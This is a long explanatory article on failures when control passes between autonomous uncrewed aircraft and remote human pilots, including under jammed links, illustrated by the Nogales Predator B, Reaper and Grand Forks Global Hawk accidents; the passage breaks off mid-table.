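# Handover failures between autonomous and remote human control when communications are jammed or unreliable

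## How control passes between a vehicle and a distant operator

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or weapon with nobody on board. Most still have an operator who watches and steers from a distance by radio, while onboard software keeps an aircraft level, holds a boat on its heading or follows a programmed route. A handover is the passing of control between the operator and the software during a mission. Sometimes the operator chooses it, but often it happens because the radio link has failed or come back. A handover goes wrong when the operator or the software is unprepared to take control, or when the operator acts on a mistaken belief about what the vehicle is doing.

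The crew of a large uncrewed aircraft works in a ground control station, a room or container of consoles and radio equipment. They cannot feel turbulence or hear the engine, and some aircraft send back no camera picture. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, noted that remotely piloted aircraft had generally had a higher accident rate than conventional ones, and many accidents appeared to reflect the difficulties of flying from a distance and the design of the controls.

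In its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flight, compares the radio link to the wires between a cockpit and the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a crewed aircraft, a break in that connection can cause the loss of the aircraft. A radio link will break now and then even where designers have duplicated it, so ICAO advises building the whole system so that a lost link does not end in a collision or an uncontrolled crash. Designers usually do this by giving the vehicle a lost-link behaviour, which is a set of actions it carries out by itself when it stops receiving commands.

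### To the machine, back to the person, and between stations

A vehicle typically takes control once its link to the operator has been interrupted for longer than a set time. ICAO's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2021), a set of international standards for the command link of civil aircraft, divides the process into states. In the nominal state, the link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight. When the link drops out, corrupts messages or delays them too long, the system enters a decision state and a timer starts. If the link recovers within a set limit, called the lost-link decision time, the system returns to the nominal state without a handover. If it does not, the system enters the lost-link state and the aircraft begins its programmed behaviour.

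In the decision state nobody has full control, because the pilot cannot steer reliably and the aircraft continues on the last instruction it received. Pilots told Shively and colleagues that they had to treat every command as possibly the last for some time. For example, a turn towards rising ground may be fatal if the link fails before the pilot can send the command to turn away.

Control can pass to the aircraft's automation on a timer, but under the ICAO standards the pilot must take a deliberate action, following the operations manual, before the system counts as nominal again after a lost-link state. If control resumed automatically, the aircraft would respond to whatever position the levers were in when the signal came back. The equipment must also signal to both the pilot and the aircraft that the link has returned. Air traffic controllers may by then have moved other traffic away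 from the lost-link route, and the ICAO manual advises the pilot to speak to them before changing the aircraft's path. Accidents to the Reaper, a large armed US aircraft, have happened around both the failure and the return of a link, including one at Kanoya in Japan.

These ICAO link standards apply from 26 November 2026. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority (2024) copied them almost word for word, with the same date, in a regulation of the same title. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers, reported a recommendation within ICAO to postpone the companion rules on operating such aircraft to November 2030. The standards and rules cover civil flight, and armed forces write their own procedures.

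On a flight over the English Channel on 17 January 2023, control passed from the pilot to the aircraft and back as planned. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2023), a Tekever AR5, an uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of about seven metres, was on patrol for the UK Border Force when it lost its satellite link at about 13:46. It switched to return-to-home mode and followed a prepared route inside its reserved airspace. At about 13:48 a backup satellite channel came online and the pilot took back command. The pilot then flew the aircraft closer to home to pick up direct radio and mobile phone links, regained the main satellite link at about 14:16, and landed at 15:21.

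Control also passes between two ground control stations, or between two consoles in the same one. Crews usually transfer it deliberately, because a flight outlasts a shift, one crew specialises in take-off and landing, or a console has failed. These handovers can fail even when the link is perfect. Shively and colleagues counted several accidents that followed a transfer between stations with different modes or settings. Once the receiving console has control, its lever positions become commands, which is how a Predator B lost engine power near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006.

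How to transfer control between two stations was still unsettled at the time. Both stations could be linked to the aircraft for a while, or the first could release control before the second took over. ICAO's manual seemed to rule out the overlap, since it allowed only one station to be in control at a time. The receiving crew also needs proof that it has control, and that it has the right aircraft; one suggestion was to switch the aircraft's lights on and off. The later ICAO standards settle part of this. The procedure must include a report on link quality, and the handover may start only if the receiving station can confirm that its own link is good enough. The standards leave it to the operator's own manual to ensure that the control levers match and that the receiving crew has been told what the aircraft is doing.

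### Uplink and downlink

The uplink carries commands to the vehicle, and the downlink carries the vehicle's video and status data to the operator. The two can fail separately. An operator who loses only the uplink can still monitor the vehicle but can't control it, while one who loses only the downlink can still send commands but has no video or status data to guide them.

If the uplink fails but the downlink still works, the operator can watch the vehicle but not control it. Many designs also relay the pilot's voice radio through the aircraft, so a pilot in this position might still read the instruments and hear the controllers but be unable to steer or reply. The vehicle detects that commands have stopped and, when the decision time runs out, starts its lost-link behaviour, which the operator can see.

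If the downlink fails while the uplink still works, the operator can send commands but receives nothing back from the vehicle. This is arguably worse than losing only the uplink, because a vehicle that checks only for incoming commands will not start its lost-link behaviour and will keep following instructions from an operator who cannot see what it is doing. If both links fail, the vehicle must act without the operator, who has to work out where it is from its programmed behaviour.

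Each end of the link can directly detect a failure only in the signal it receives. To learn that its own transmissions are not arriving, it relies on information sent back over the direction that still works. ICAO therefore suggests a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at regular intervals, and acknowledgements of messages in both directions. It treats the loss of either direction as a lost link, though it considers one-way loss less likely with data than with voice. Neither measure helps once both directions are down, so an operator who sent a command just before the break cannot find out whether it arrived.

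Some backup links are designed to carry less than the main link. The AR5's main satellite channel carries commands, telemetry (readings of the aircraft's position, speed and state) and video. Its backup gives priority to command and control and, according to the AAIB, cannot transmit data.

A lost link may not be obvious on the operator's screen. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft emergency procedure for drones flown over a mobile phone network, lists the signs: an announcement that the connection is lost, a red aircraft symbol, old telemetry, and a position that no longer updates. Because the symbol stays on the map at the aircraft's last reported position, an operator who misses the announcement can easily mistake that position for the current one.

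### Delay, thin links and interference

A link can also work badly without failing. Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its effect. Distance causes some of this delay. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a command travels at least 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture showing the result takes just as long to return, so the total is roughly half a second before counting any delay from equipment. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, an aircraft controlled through satellites sometimes takes several seconds to respond. Distance cannot account for all of that, and Shively and colleagues identify signal processing at either end of the link as another source of delay.

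When the link to an aircraft is delayed, the operator sees where the aircraft was a moment ago, and commands take effect late. Suppose the aircraft drifts left. The operator corrects to the right, sees no change, and corrects again. Both corrections then take effect, and the aircraft swings too far right. Pilots call this a pilot-induced oscillation. In the research that Shively and colleagues collected, delays as short as 50 milliseconds noticeably harmed manual control, and delays of a second or more made it extremely difficult. A 2012 US military design standard limits the delay between an input and the display of its result to 100 milliseconds, but it is unclear whether the limit applies to anything except direct manual flying.

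Delay matters much less if the operator only picks a destination or switches on a light. These commands can wait for seconds or even minutes because the software does the continuous steering. Designers can therefore make up for a poor link with more automation on board, though the operator then usually makes fewer, broader decisions. Diotalevi reported in 2026 that delay might also require air traffic controllers to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic, especially near airports, but the results of that study were not yet out.

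A low-bandwidth link carries little data per second. Video needs the most data, so the operator often gets a coarse, jerky or missing picture while commands still get through. The ICAO standards rank the messages on a civil command link for when capacity is short, with flight control first, then urgent collision warnings, air traffic control and safety telemetry, and routine telemetry further down. This order is sensible for keeping an aircraft in the air, but it helps less when an operator has to recognise something on the ground. The operator may still have full control but lack the information to use it well.

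An intermittent link can drop for a tiny fraction of a second or for several minutes, and the pilot may not notice the short breaks. Repeated breaks are harder to deal with because the operator may resume a task each time the link returns, and the next break then interrupts it. In such conditions the ICAO manual allows a pilot to start the lost-link procedure deliberately while the link still partly works, because a predictable aircraft is safer than one that keeps switching between remote and automatic control. Shively and colleagues heard accounts of crews who entered very long times into the lost-link timer so that the procedure would never start. This spares the crew repeated false alarms, but if the link is really lost, the aircraft keeps flying on its last command.

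Jamming is deliberate radio interference that blocks a control or navigation signal. When it affects the control link, the operator sees frozen video and old data, and commands have no effect, much as in any other loss of the link. The manual lists jamming as one possible cause among many, along with hills and buildings, weather, equipment faults, a wrong switch setting and a botched handover between stations, and warns that the pilot will generally have no direct information about which it is. Yet the right response depends on the cause. Flying higher may restore a link blocked by a hill, but it may do nothing against a jammer.

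When jamming affects satellite navigation but not the control link, the operator may keep a clear picture and full command of a vehicle that can no longer determine its own position. Jamming both at once is the hardest case, because many lost-link behaviours, such as returning home, rely on navigation.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Jamming leaves a visible gap in the operator's information, but a vehicle with a spoofed navigation receiver can report a steady, plausible and wrong position while the screen looks normal. The operator can still send commands, but bases them on the wrong position. A mismatch between the map and the camera picture may be the only clue. If the vehicle accepted spoofed commands, control would pass to an unauthorised sender. ICAO's standards require that an aircraft can establish at any time that an authorised station controls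 it. Military writers use the phrase "contested environment" for a setting in which an adversary tries to block, degrade or falsify communications and navigation.

### What the vehicle does alone

The operator or planner chooses a vehicle's lost-link behaviour in advance, for circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Each of the handful of common behaviours is reasonable in some situations but dangerous in others.

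Holding means circling or keeping position while waiting for the link to return, and it suits short breaks. The AR5 can hold for a set period and then fly a prepared route home. Holding is dangerous when the link stays down and no further step is planned. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a border patrol aircraft whose lost-link route was a loop that did not end in a landing. If the link did not return, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. In a contested environment, a hold may also keep the vehicle inside the jammed area, flying a pattern that an enemy can predict.

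When an aircraft returns home, the link often improves on the way, but the ICAO manual warns that home may be hours away and may no longer be able to accept an aircraft that nobody commands. Terrain and other traffic may also lie in between. Lamprecht's procedure for small drones opens with a warning that the automatic return itself may damage property or injure people. A return also relies on settings entered earlier. In the border patrol programme, the NTSB found that a pilot had set the lost-link altitude at take-off and not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one.

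ICAO expects most operators to prefer landing at the nearest suitable site, since this keeps the uncommanded part of the flight short and uses a place that has agreed to receive such aircraft. Without an agreed site, the aircraft would land on whatever is below, which could be a road, a crowd or open water.

Continuing the task after losing the link can be right for a short flight in nearly empty airspace. On a long flight, the aircraft might cross several borders with no one in command, even for days, and arrive at a busy airport in weather nobody planned for. With a weapon, the danger is that civilians may enter the target area after the link is lost, when the operator can no longer call off the attack.

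Stopping suits a ground vehicle better than a boat, which drifts once its engine stops and may enter a shipping lane. An aircraft can stop only by ending its flight. ICAO advises against doing this immediately in most situations because the descent could endanger other aircraft and people below, though regulators may require it in some. An aircraft can also climb to regain the signal, but this is hazardous in controlled airspace if controllers have not had time to clear the levels above.

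The right response to a lost link changes as the vehicle moves, but the operator can update it only while the link works. If the settings are out of date when the link fails, the vehicle will follow instructions meant for an earlier situation. Under ICAO's manual, pilots should therefore update the alternative landing sites during the flight as position and weather change, and they are responsible for telling air traffic control which option the aircraft will follow.

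### Modes and who decides

A mode is a state of the control system that determines what the machine does and how it responds to each control input. For example, lifting a foot from the accelerator slows a car when cruise control is off, but when it is on, the car holds its set speed. A driver who has forgotten that it is on may come up behind a lorry, lift the foot and find that the car doesn't slow down. This is mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode the system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in. On an empty road the mismatch can last for miles without harm, because the car behaves the same way in either mode. It becomes dangerous when the driver first makes an input that has different effects in the two modes.

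The same car has adjustable autonomy, which means that theเสplit of decisions between person and machine can change during operation. The driver hands over control of the speed but keeps the steering, then takes the speed back by touching the brake. Some systems also switch themselves off, for instance when dirt covers a sensor, and the driver is then responsible for the speed again, even if they haven't heard the warning chime.

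A driver feels within a second or two that the car is not slowing, but a remote operator has only the display. When the link is lost, the machine changes mode just when the display is no longer accurate. The ICAO standards call for a real-time indication of link quality and an alert when the link is interrupted. These inform the pilot about the link, but the pilot still has to remember which behaviour the aircraft is carrying out and with what settings.

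Weapons are also subject to a demand for meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use of force to answer for it. People disagree about what would satisfy this requirement, including in the United Nations proposals on autonomous weapons. Link loss intensifies the disagreement because an operator may approve a target and then lose all contact with the weapon before it strikes, and people differ on whether the earlier approval is enough control.

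Four questions apply to every handover, whatever the vehicle. The AR5 flight over the Channel, which went well, is one example of how they can be answered.

- Who had control? The pilot had it until about 13:46, the return-to-home mode for roughly two minutes, and then the pilot again.
- Who believed they had it? The pilot carried out the procedure for a lost satellite link, so the belief fitted the facts.
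- What triggered the change? A fault in the satellite antenna, whose exact nature the investigators had not found when they published, took control away, and the backup channel brought it back.
- What did the receiving side know? The aircraft had a route that its operator had agreed with air traffic control before take-off. The pilot took over again through a channel with no capacity for data, and flew towards home to gain a second link.

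## The Predator B crash at Nogales in 2006

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B on night patrol along the US–Mexican border crashed about ten nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport in Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The radio link was working when the pilot moved control from one console to another in the same ground control station. The second console shut off the fuel to the engine. The pilot then handed the aircraft over to its lost-link behaviour, which could not restart the engine.

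The aircraft, a turboprop with a 66-foot wingspan, belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, supplied the pilots under contract. According to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), this was the NTSB's first investigation of a crash involving an uncrewed aircraft. The ground control station recorded its own data, so the investigators could determine exactly when much of what happened took place.

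### A lever with two functions

The ground control station, at Libby Army Airfield, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from console 1, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from console 2. If console 1 failed, the pilot could move control to console 2. Both had the same levers, but each lever's function depended on whether its console was controlling the aircraft or the camera.

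One of these was the condition lever. On the flying console it controlled the fuel valve and the propeller, and on the camera console it controlled the iris, the opening that lets in light.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Widens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris at its current setting |
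| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the airflow) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was harmless while console 2 controlled only the camera. Once console 2 controlled the aircraft, that position was a command to stop the engine. Unlike the driver in the cruise control example, the pilot did not have to touch anything for the mode confusion to cause harm.

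The only protection was a checklist, and the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reproduces its five numbered items. The first two required the stability augmentation system to be on and the ignition to be set to "hot". The other three required matching lever positions between the consoles, starting with the lever that controlled fuel and propeller. The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back.

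### The transfer to console 2

Take-off was due at 17:00 on 24 April, but an avionics technician could not establish an uplink from console 1. On the manufacturer's advice, he swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51. A log in the station listed 16 lockups, or frozen screens, since the previous December, affecting both consoles. According to the NTSB, CBP and General Atomics had come to accept lockups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. The NTSB warned that swapping the cards might have moved an unsolved problem to the backup console.

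The accident pilot began his second shift of the night at 03:00. He had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no condition lever to match between consoles. He had not completed five of his training events, including handover procedures on the ground and in the air. A CBP employee who was still training to approve pilots had verbally agreed that he could fly if an instructor was in the station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

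Soon afterwards the lower screen on console 1 went blank, then came back with frozen data. The technician confirmed the lockup from a status page on console 2 and advised the pilot to switch to console 2. The pilot phoned his instructor, and at some point asked the Border Patrol agent to give up the seat at that console. The agent left the station. The technician should then have acted as co-pilot for the checklist, but did not.

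The pilot told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He did check its first two items, that the ignition was hot and the stability system was on, but he did not match the levers. Control passed to console 2 at 03:32:57. A second later the recorder logged the lever in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on a display in front of the pilot. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

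The engine-out warning was easy to miss. On console 1, the head-up display, the pilot's main forward view, normally showed engine readings, which turned red when something was wrong. Console 2 was still set up for a camera operator, who did not need engine readings, so its head-up display did not show them. The warning was on the lower, head-down display, among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant they had lost the Iridium satellite link, a backup channel.

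Console 2 was working, but the pilot suspected that it had locked up too. The system displayed no message to identify a lockup, and with a blank head-up display he could not easily tell whether his inputs had any effect. Johnson and Shea (2008), in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, add that the earlier swapping of circuit cards gave him reason to fear a second failure. The NTSB concluded from the recorded data that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. He would have had to move the lever forward, since the engine could not restart with it in the middle.

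### The handover to the aircraft

The technician suggested triggering the aircraft's lost-link behaviour and switched off the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link. The crew expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route while they tried to regain control from a second, mobile ground control station that was already running. This was a reasonable response to two frozen consoles, but it required a working engine. The recorder lost all telemetry and video at 03:35:03, just over two minutes after the transfer to console 2.

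The aircraft started its lost-link route, but it was gliding. The main radio link needed a clear line of sight to the ground station, and the aircraft soon sank too low for that in the mountainous terrain. The instructor reached the station just after the technician cut the link. He looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. He then tried to contact the aircraft from both ground stations, but it was already out of reach.

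The Predator B had backups for a lost link and for a stopped engine, and the closed fuel valve disabled both. Without the engine, the aircraft ran on its battery and automatically switched off some equipment to save power. This included the Iridium link, which a pilot could have used to send simple autopilot commands beyond line of sight. The automatic ignition system also worked only when Iridium was on, and the lost-link software could not reopen the fuel valve. Console 2's satellite control was already out of order before the flight because a component had not been repaired.

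The crew was also mistaken about the route. The pilot who prepared the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and the software skipped the opening climb if the aircraft was already near or above the altitude entered. The aircraft was patrolling at about 15,000 feet, so it would not have made the climb the crew expected, even with the engine running.

The transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control, also lost power. At 03:39:45 the controller told the pilot that radar contact was lost and closed the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground. The pilot reported a lost link but did not mention that the aircraft had descended below 14,000 feet, the floor of its reserved airspace. Controllers expected it to fly at 15,000 feet on the route they had seen in earlier lost-link events. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared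 an emergency. The aircraft hit the ground at about 03:50, and searchers found the wreckage at 06:30.

### Pilot error, design and organisation

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist when he switched consoles, and his instructor was absent, although he was approved to fly only with the instructor present. The contributing factors it listed were the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's chairman, said that "the pilot is still the pilot", whether at a remote console or on a flight deck, and called for rigorous training.

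The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. It asked CBP to have warnings ranked by urgency, with distinct signals for engine failures and console lockups, and to provide a way to restart the engine without line-of-sight control when the link is lost. It also asked CBP to find the cause of the lockups, keep a backup pilot available, train pilots properly in emergency procedures, and plan lost-link routes that could end in a safe crash zone. The other five recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including one to apply the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to uncrewed ones.

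One design change proposed after the accident would have blocked any transfer between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge whether this worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details. It therefore recommended that CBP require General Atomics to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns, without specifying a method. At Nogales a block would probably have done little harm, because the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading, and the pilot could have spared the few seconds needed to move the levers.

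*Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also called for a warning and a lockout. They sorted the causes of the accident into four levels: unsafe acts by operators, the conditions that made those acts likely, poor supervision, and organisational failings. They counted the skipped checklist as an unsafe act, but traced it to the design of the lever, a lack of simulator training and confusion over who could approve a pilot. They thought the NTSB concentrated on the immediate causes and on operators' errors, even though those errors probably resulted from faulty design and management. They argued that more training would not be enough, because designers have to allow for operators' mistakes.

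This criticism is fair to the statement of probable cause, which does not mention the lever, but less fair to the NTSB's work as a whole. Carrigan and colleagues said that the need for reliability analysis and the organisations' complacency did not come directly from the NTSB's report. Yet in its recommendation letter the NTSB criticised CBP for not requiring a full safety assessment from General Atomics, and both organisations for accepting the lockups. It also warned that giving one lever two functions could lead to an unintended engine shutdown.

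Johnson and Shea put more weight on regulation. CBP both ran the flights and oversaw their safety, and Johnson and Shea argued that an independent regulator might have acted on the problems sooner. They also suspected that operators accept makeshift repairs on uncrewed aircraft that they would never allow on crewed ones, because nobody is on board. To fix the display problem, they suggested that a console could switch to the pilot's layout automatically when it takes over control of the aircraft.

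Following the checklist would almost certainly have kept the engine running. But a checklist takes attention, often when the pilot has little to spare. In June 2016 a Reaper stalled over a Nevada test range while its pilot was preoccupied with a handover checklist and missed the visual and audible warnings. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot's decision to put the checklist first was part of the cause.

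### Similar failures before and after Nogales

In July 2004, the crew of an Altair, an aircraft derived from the Predator B, had gone through nearly the same sequence during a US Coast Guard test. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a report for the FAA, describes the incident from a personal account. The left console malfunctioned and the crew moved control to the right one, which took long enough for the aircraft to enter its lost-link mode. The uplink returned, but the engine stopped as the right console came online, apparently because a fuel control switch there was in the wrong position. The aircraft was high enough, and the crew still had a link to it, so the pilot was able to restart the engine using a checklist and climb back to the original altitude.

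*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) had described the incident 16 months before the Nogales crash. It also covered an earlier Predator crash, in which a crew performed the steps of a handover between stations in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the stability system. Williams concluded that people receiving an aircraft should know what commands their station will send once it has control. In his 2006 report, published the month of the Nogales crash, he proposed "yoking" the two stations by adding a handover procedure to ensure that every setting at the receiving station matched the sending station's.

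Williams also described an accident that matching levers would not have prevented. After an Army Shadow, a small surveillance drone, was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The drone's broken antenna did not receive the command, which stayed active in the ground station's software. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the command and crashed.

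A transfer can also go wrong before take-off. In slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI, 2021), a pilot recalls handing over an aircraft that was idling with its parking brake on. The receiving station was set to brake off and 80 per cent power, and the aircraft jumped its wheel chocks.

Ten years after Nogales, an Air Force crew lost a Predator in a very similar way. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes how the crew's first console locked up on 8 March 2016, just as they lost the data link. They switched to the second console, where the throttle was at idle. Both directions of the link came back, but the downlink failed again after about five seconds. The crew believed the uplink had failed too and the aircraft was flying its lost-link route, but it was still receiving commands from the second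 console, including the idle throttle, and it descended until it hit the ground.

The board attributed this crash mainly to the lack of any clear sign that the uplink was still working, combined with the throttle position and an autopilot setting that held the airspeed. It also found that the emergency checklists gave too little guidance, and that an instructor who was not scheduled to join the crew added to the confusion. These findings weaken the case for relying on a checklist and an instructor, whose absence the NTSB had named as the probable cause at Nogales.

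In 2015 a Reaper crashed after a handover between two ground stations. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft's generator failed on 24 November during a mission in the Central Command area, which covers the Middle East. The aircraft was 80 minutes from its home station but only 20 from another that could land it, and Air Force guidance required the crew to use the nearer one. The crew judged that the battery would last. The nearer station took control at about 14:32 GMT, with the aircraft at roughly 14,000 feet.

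The original crew immediately saw a "beta" indication on their display, meaning the propeller was producing reverse thrust, which is normally used to slow the aircraft on the ground. Airspeed fell to about 75 knots and the aircraft stalled. The receiving crew typed "take it back" in a chat channel, but by then neither station had control, and the aircraft lost about 8,000 feet in under a minute. The original crew regained control by satellite just above 6,000 feet but found that all three flight control assemblies had failed. They steered the $9.9 million aircraft into unpopulated ground.

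The receiving crew then reported that their "detent calibrations" were wrong. Detents are the stops that mark set positions in a lever's travel. The station had not been calibrated for a Reaper, and the board named this as the cause, though it could not interview the receiving crew. Either a throttle pin was in the position for the older Predator, or the software had the wrong forward and aft limits for the throttle. A misconfigured throttle had already put another Reaper into reverse thrust over Nevada in December 2012, and the U.S. Air Force found that the pilot had not recognised what was happening before the aircraft stalled and crashed.

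A block that only compares lever positions could miss a calibration fault like this. The throttles at both stations might be in the same position while one commands forward thrust and the other reverse. To catch the fault before the receiving station takes control, the system would have to compare the commands each station would send to the aircraft.

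## The Global Hawk crash at Grand Forks in 2021

Pilots fly a Global Hawk with a keyboard and mouse. They choose a route or type in an altitude, and the software steers. A crew taking over the aircraft therefore needs to know which plan the software is following and what it will do next. On 6 August 2021, a crew at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota took over a Global Hawk without knowing this. The aircraft flew past the runway and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles to the north, injuring nobody.

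The aircraft was an RQ-4B Block 40, a reconnaissance jet built by Northrop Grumman. The US Air Force had ten of this version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, and valued this one at $64 million when it bought it in 2012. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) is the official summary of the accident investigation board's 38-page report, and FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance* quotes the report on the final approach.

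### From a locked workstation to a missed approach

Two ground stations normally share a Global Hawk flight. The launch and recovery element handles take-off and landing, and the mission control element flies the aircraft in between. This aircraft took off on 5 August on a planned 23-hour flight to support an exercise. It had been flying for nearly 14 hours when the mission control workstation locked up at about 06:16. It was then at 54,000 feet, 19,000 feet above its planned altitude, because an earlier command had overridden the plan.

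After the lockup, the aircraft headed back to base on a preprogrammed route. It should have descended in time for the initial approach fix, the point where an approach to the runway begins, but it could do so only if the mission control pilot cut the ground station's connection to it. Procedure required the pilot to do this promptly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft would then have landed by itself.

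The pilot left the connection up. The aircraft reached the initial approach fix without having descended as planned, and its software selected the missed-approach route, which takes an aircraft around for another landing attempt. The aircraft started to descend on this route, and the pilot cut the connection only after it had passed over the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway begins.

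Accounts differ on what triggered the missed approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes it to the pilot cutting the connection after the final approach fix. The board, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes it to the connection still being up at the initial approach fix. Air Combat Command also says the aircraft was already on the missed-approach route when the pilot disconnected. The board's version is better supported, and it means that the harm came from waiting too long to disconnect, not from the disconnection itself.

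### Why a clean break would have been safer

At Grand Forks, the pilot could no longer control the aircraft even though its link was still working. Onboard software can easily detect that signals have stopped, which triggers the lost-link behaviour, but it has much more difficulty detecting that the signals are coming from a workstation whose pilot can no longer enter commands.

As a result, the aircraft steered itself home but stayed high, most likely because the earlier altitude command was still in force. *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, a set of slides from early in the programme by Molinari, a Global Hawk pilot, describes a mode called on-track control, in which the pilot changes the altitude or speed while the aircraft keeps following its programmed path over the ground. An altitude entered this way can stay in force after the situation it was meant for has passed. If the software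 held 54,000 feet for as long as a ground station was connected, the aircraft would have flown the correct route home but too high. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the aircraft began to descend on the missed-approach route before the pilot disconnected.

*Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) describes why pilots of the RQ-4D Phoenix, a version of the Global Hawk, may switch off all the backup links near a border. Cantwell flew the aircraft as commander of a NATO surveillance force. Switching between links takes time, and meanwhile the aircraft continues on the pilot's last input at 350 knots. It covers nearly three nautical miles in half a minute, and a turn often needs a radius of more than five miles. With the backups off, the aircraft responds at once while the primary link works, and immediately turns away from the border under its lost-link programme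 if that link fails. This makes losing the link more likely, but the pilot knows what the aircraft will do when it happens.

The mission control pilot at Grand Forks had to make a similar choice, but with a frozen workstation and a deadline that was a point on the route rather than a time. Disconnecting also goes against a crew's usual aim. The aircraft's current manual, Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), tells a pilot who has lost the link to make every effort to re-establish it. That is sensible after a complete failure, but when the link was live and the workstation was unusable, it was safer to disconnect and let the automation take over fully.

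### The second crew's altitude command

Soon after the disconnection, a pilot in the launch and recovery element and an instructor pilot re-established contact with the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, they had orders to salvage the flight and continue the mission. But the aircraft was well into a routine that would end in a landing.

The launch and recovery pilot was slow to configure his workstation, which delayed his control of the aircraft. He then sent an altitude override when the situation called for a new route. According to Molinari's slides, an override directly sets a heading, altitude, rate of climb or descent, or airspeed, while a "Go To" command sends the aircraft to a chosen waypoint, a programmed point on the map, from which it resumes its planned flight. A new route would have taken the aircraft off the approach, but the override changed only its altitude.

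The altitude override left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high at the final approach fix. An approach sets a height for each distance from the runway. The override replaced a planned height with one the pilot had chosen, but the aircraft kept flying along the path, so it had less and less distance left to descend. The board's published findings do not include the altitude he entered. However, a crew that meant to continue the mission had an obvious reason to stay high and may not have thought of the command as part of a landing.

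An aircraft cannot easily lose 4,000 extra feet at that stage. On a typical three-degree approach it descends about 320 feet per nautical mile, so it would need another 12 or 13 nautical miles. The Global Hawk is also poorly suited to steep descents. According to the 2026 manual, it can glide 150 nautical miles with the engine out, and according to Molinari, the fastest descent a pilot can command in override is 1,600 feet per minute. At that rate, 4,000 feet takes two and a half minutes. The aircraft tried to land, could not descend fast enough and overshot the base. It hit the ground near the town of Gilby at about 07:00, according to Grand Forks Air Force Base, some 44 minutes after the lockup.

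### The logic that the crew did not know

The Global Hawk had one missed-approach route available for this landing. After flying it and crossing the final approach fix for a second time, the aircraft would try to land whatever its height, unless a pilot commanded a new route. In the board's words, "the aircraft was committed to its attempt to land". Northrop Grumman had designed it this way. There is a case for such a limit, because an aircraft without a pilot that kept going round would eventually run out of fuel.

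Neither the pilot nor the instructor knew about this rule. They may well have expected the aircraft to reject a bad approach, as Global Hawks do in other circumstances. Cantwell writes that the RQ-4D goes round automatically if it detects a problem with its navigation, approach angle or fuel balance. But pilots disable this protection in icing conditions so that the aircraft does not climb back into the ice. The "Land" command in Molinari's slides can disable it too. If the pilot sends the command before the initial approach fix, the aircraft flies to that fix and follows the normal approach. If the pilot sends it after the fix, it means "must land" and blocks the automatic go-around. Pilots therefore have to remember both which command they sent and where the aircraft was when they sent it.

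The three pilots each had a different part of the picture, or the same part as each other, at the moment when it mattered.

| Pilot | What the pilot knew | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control pilot, before the initial approach fix | The workstation had locked up. It is unclear whether the pilot realised that the aircraft was not descending as planned. | Flying the route home, too high to begin its approach |
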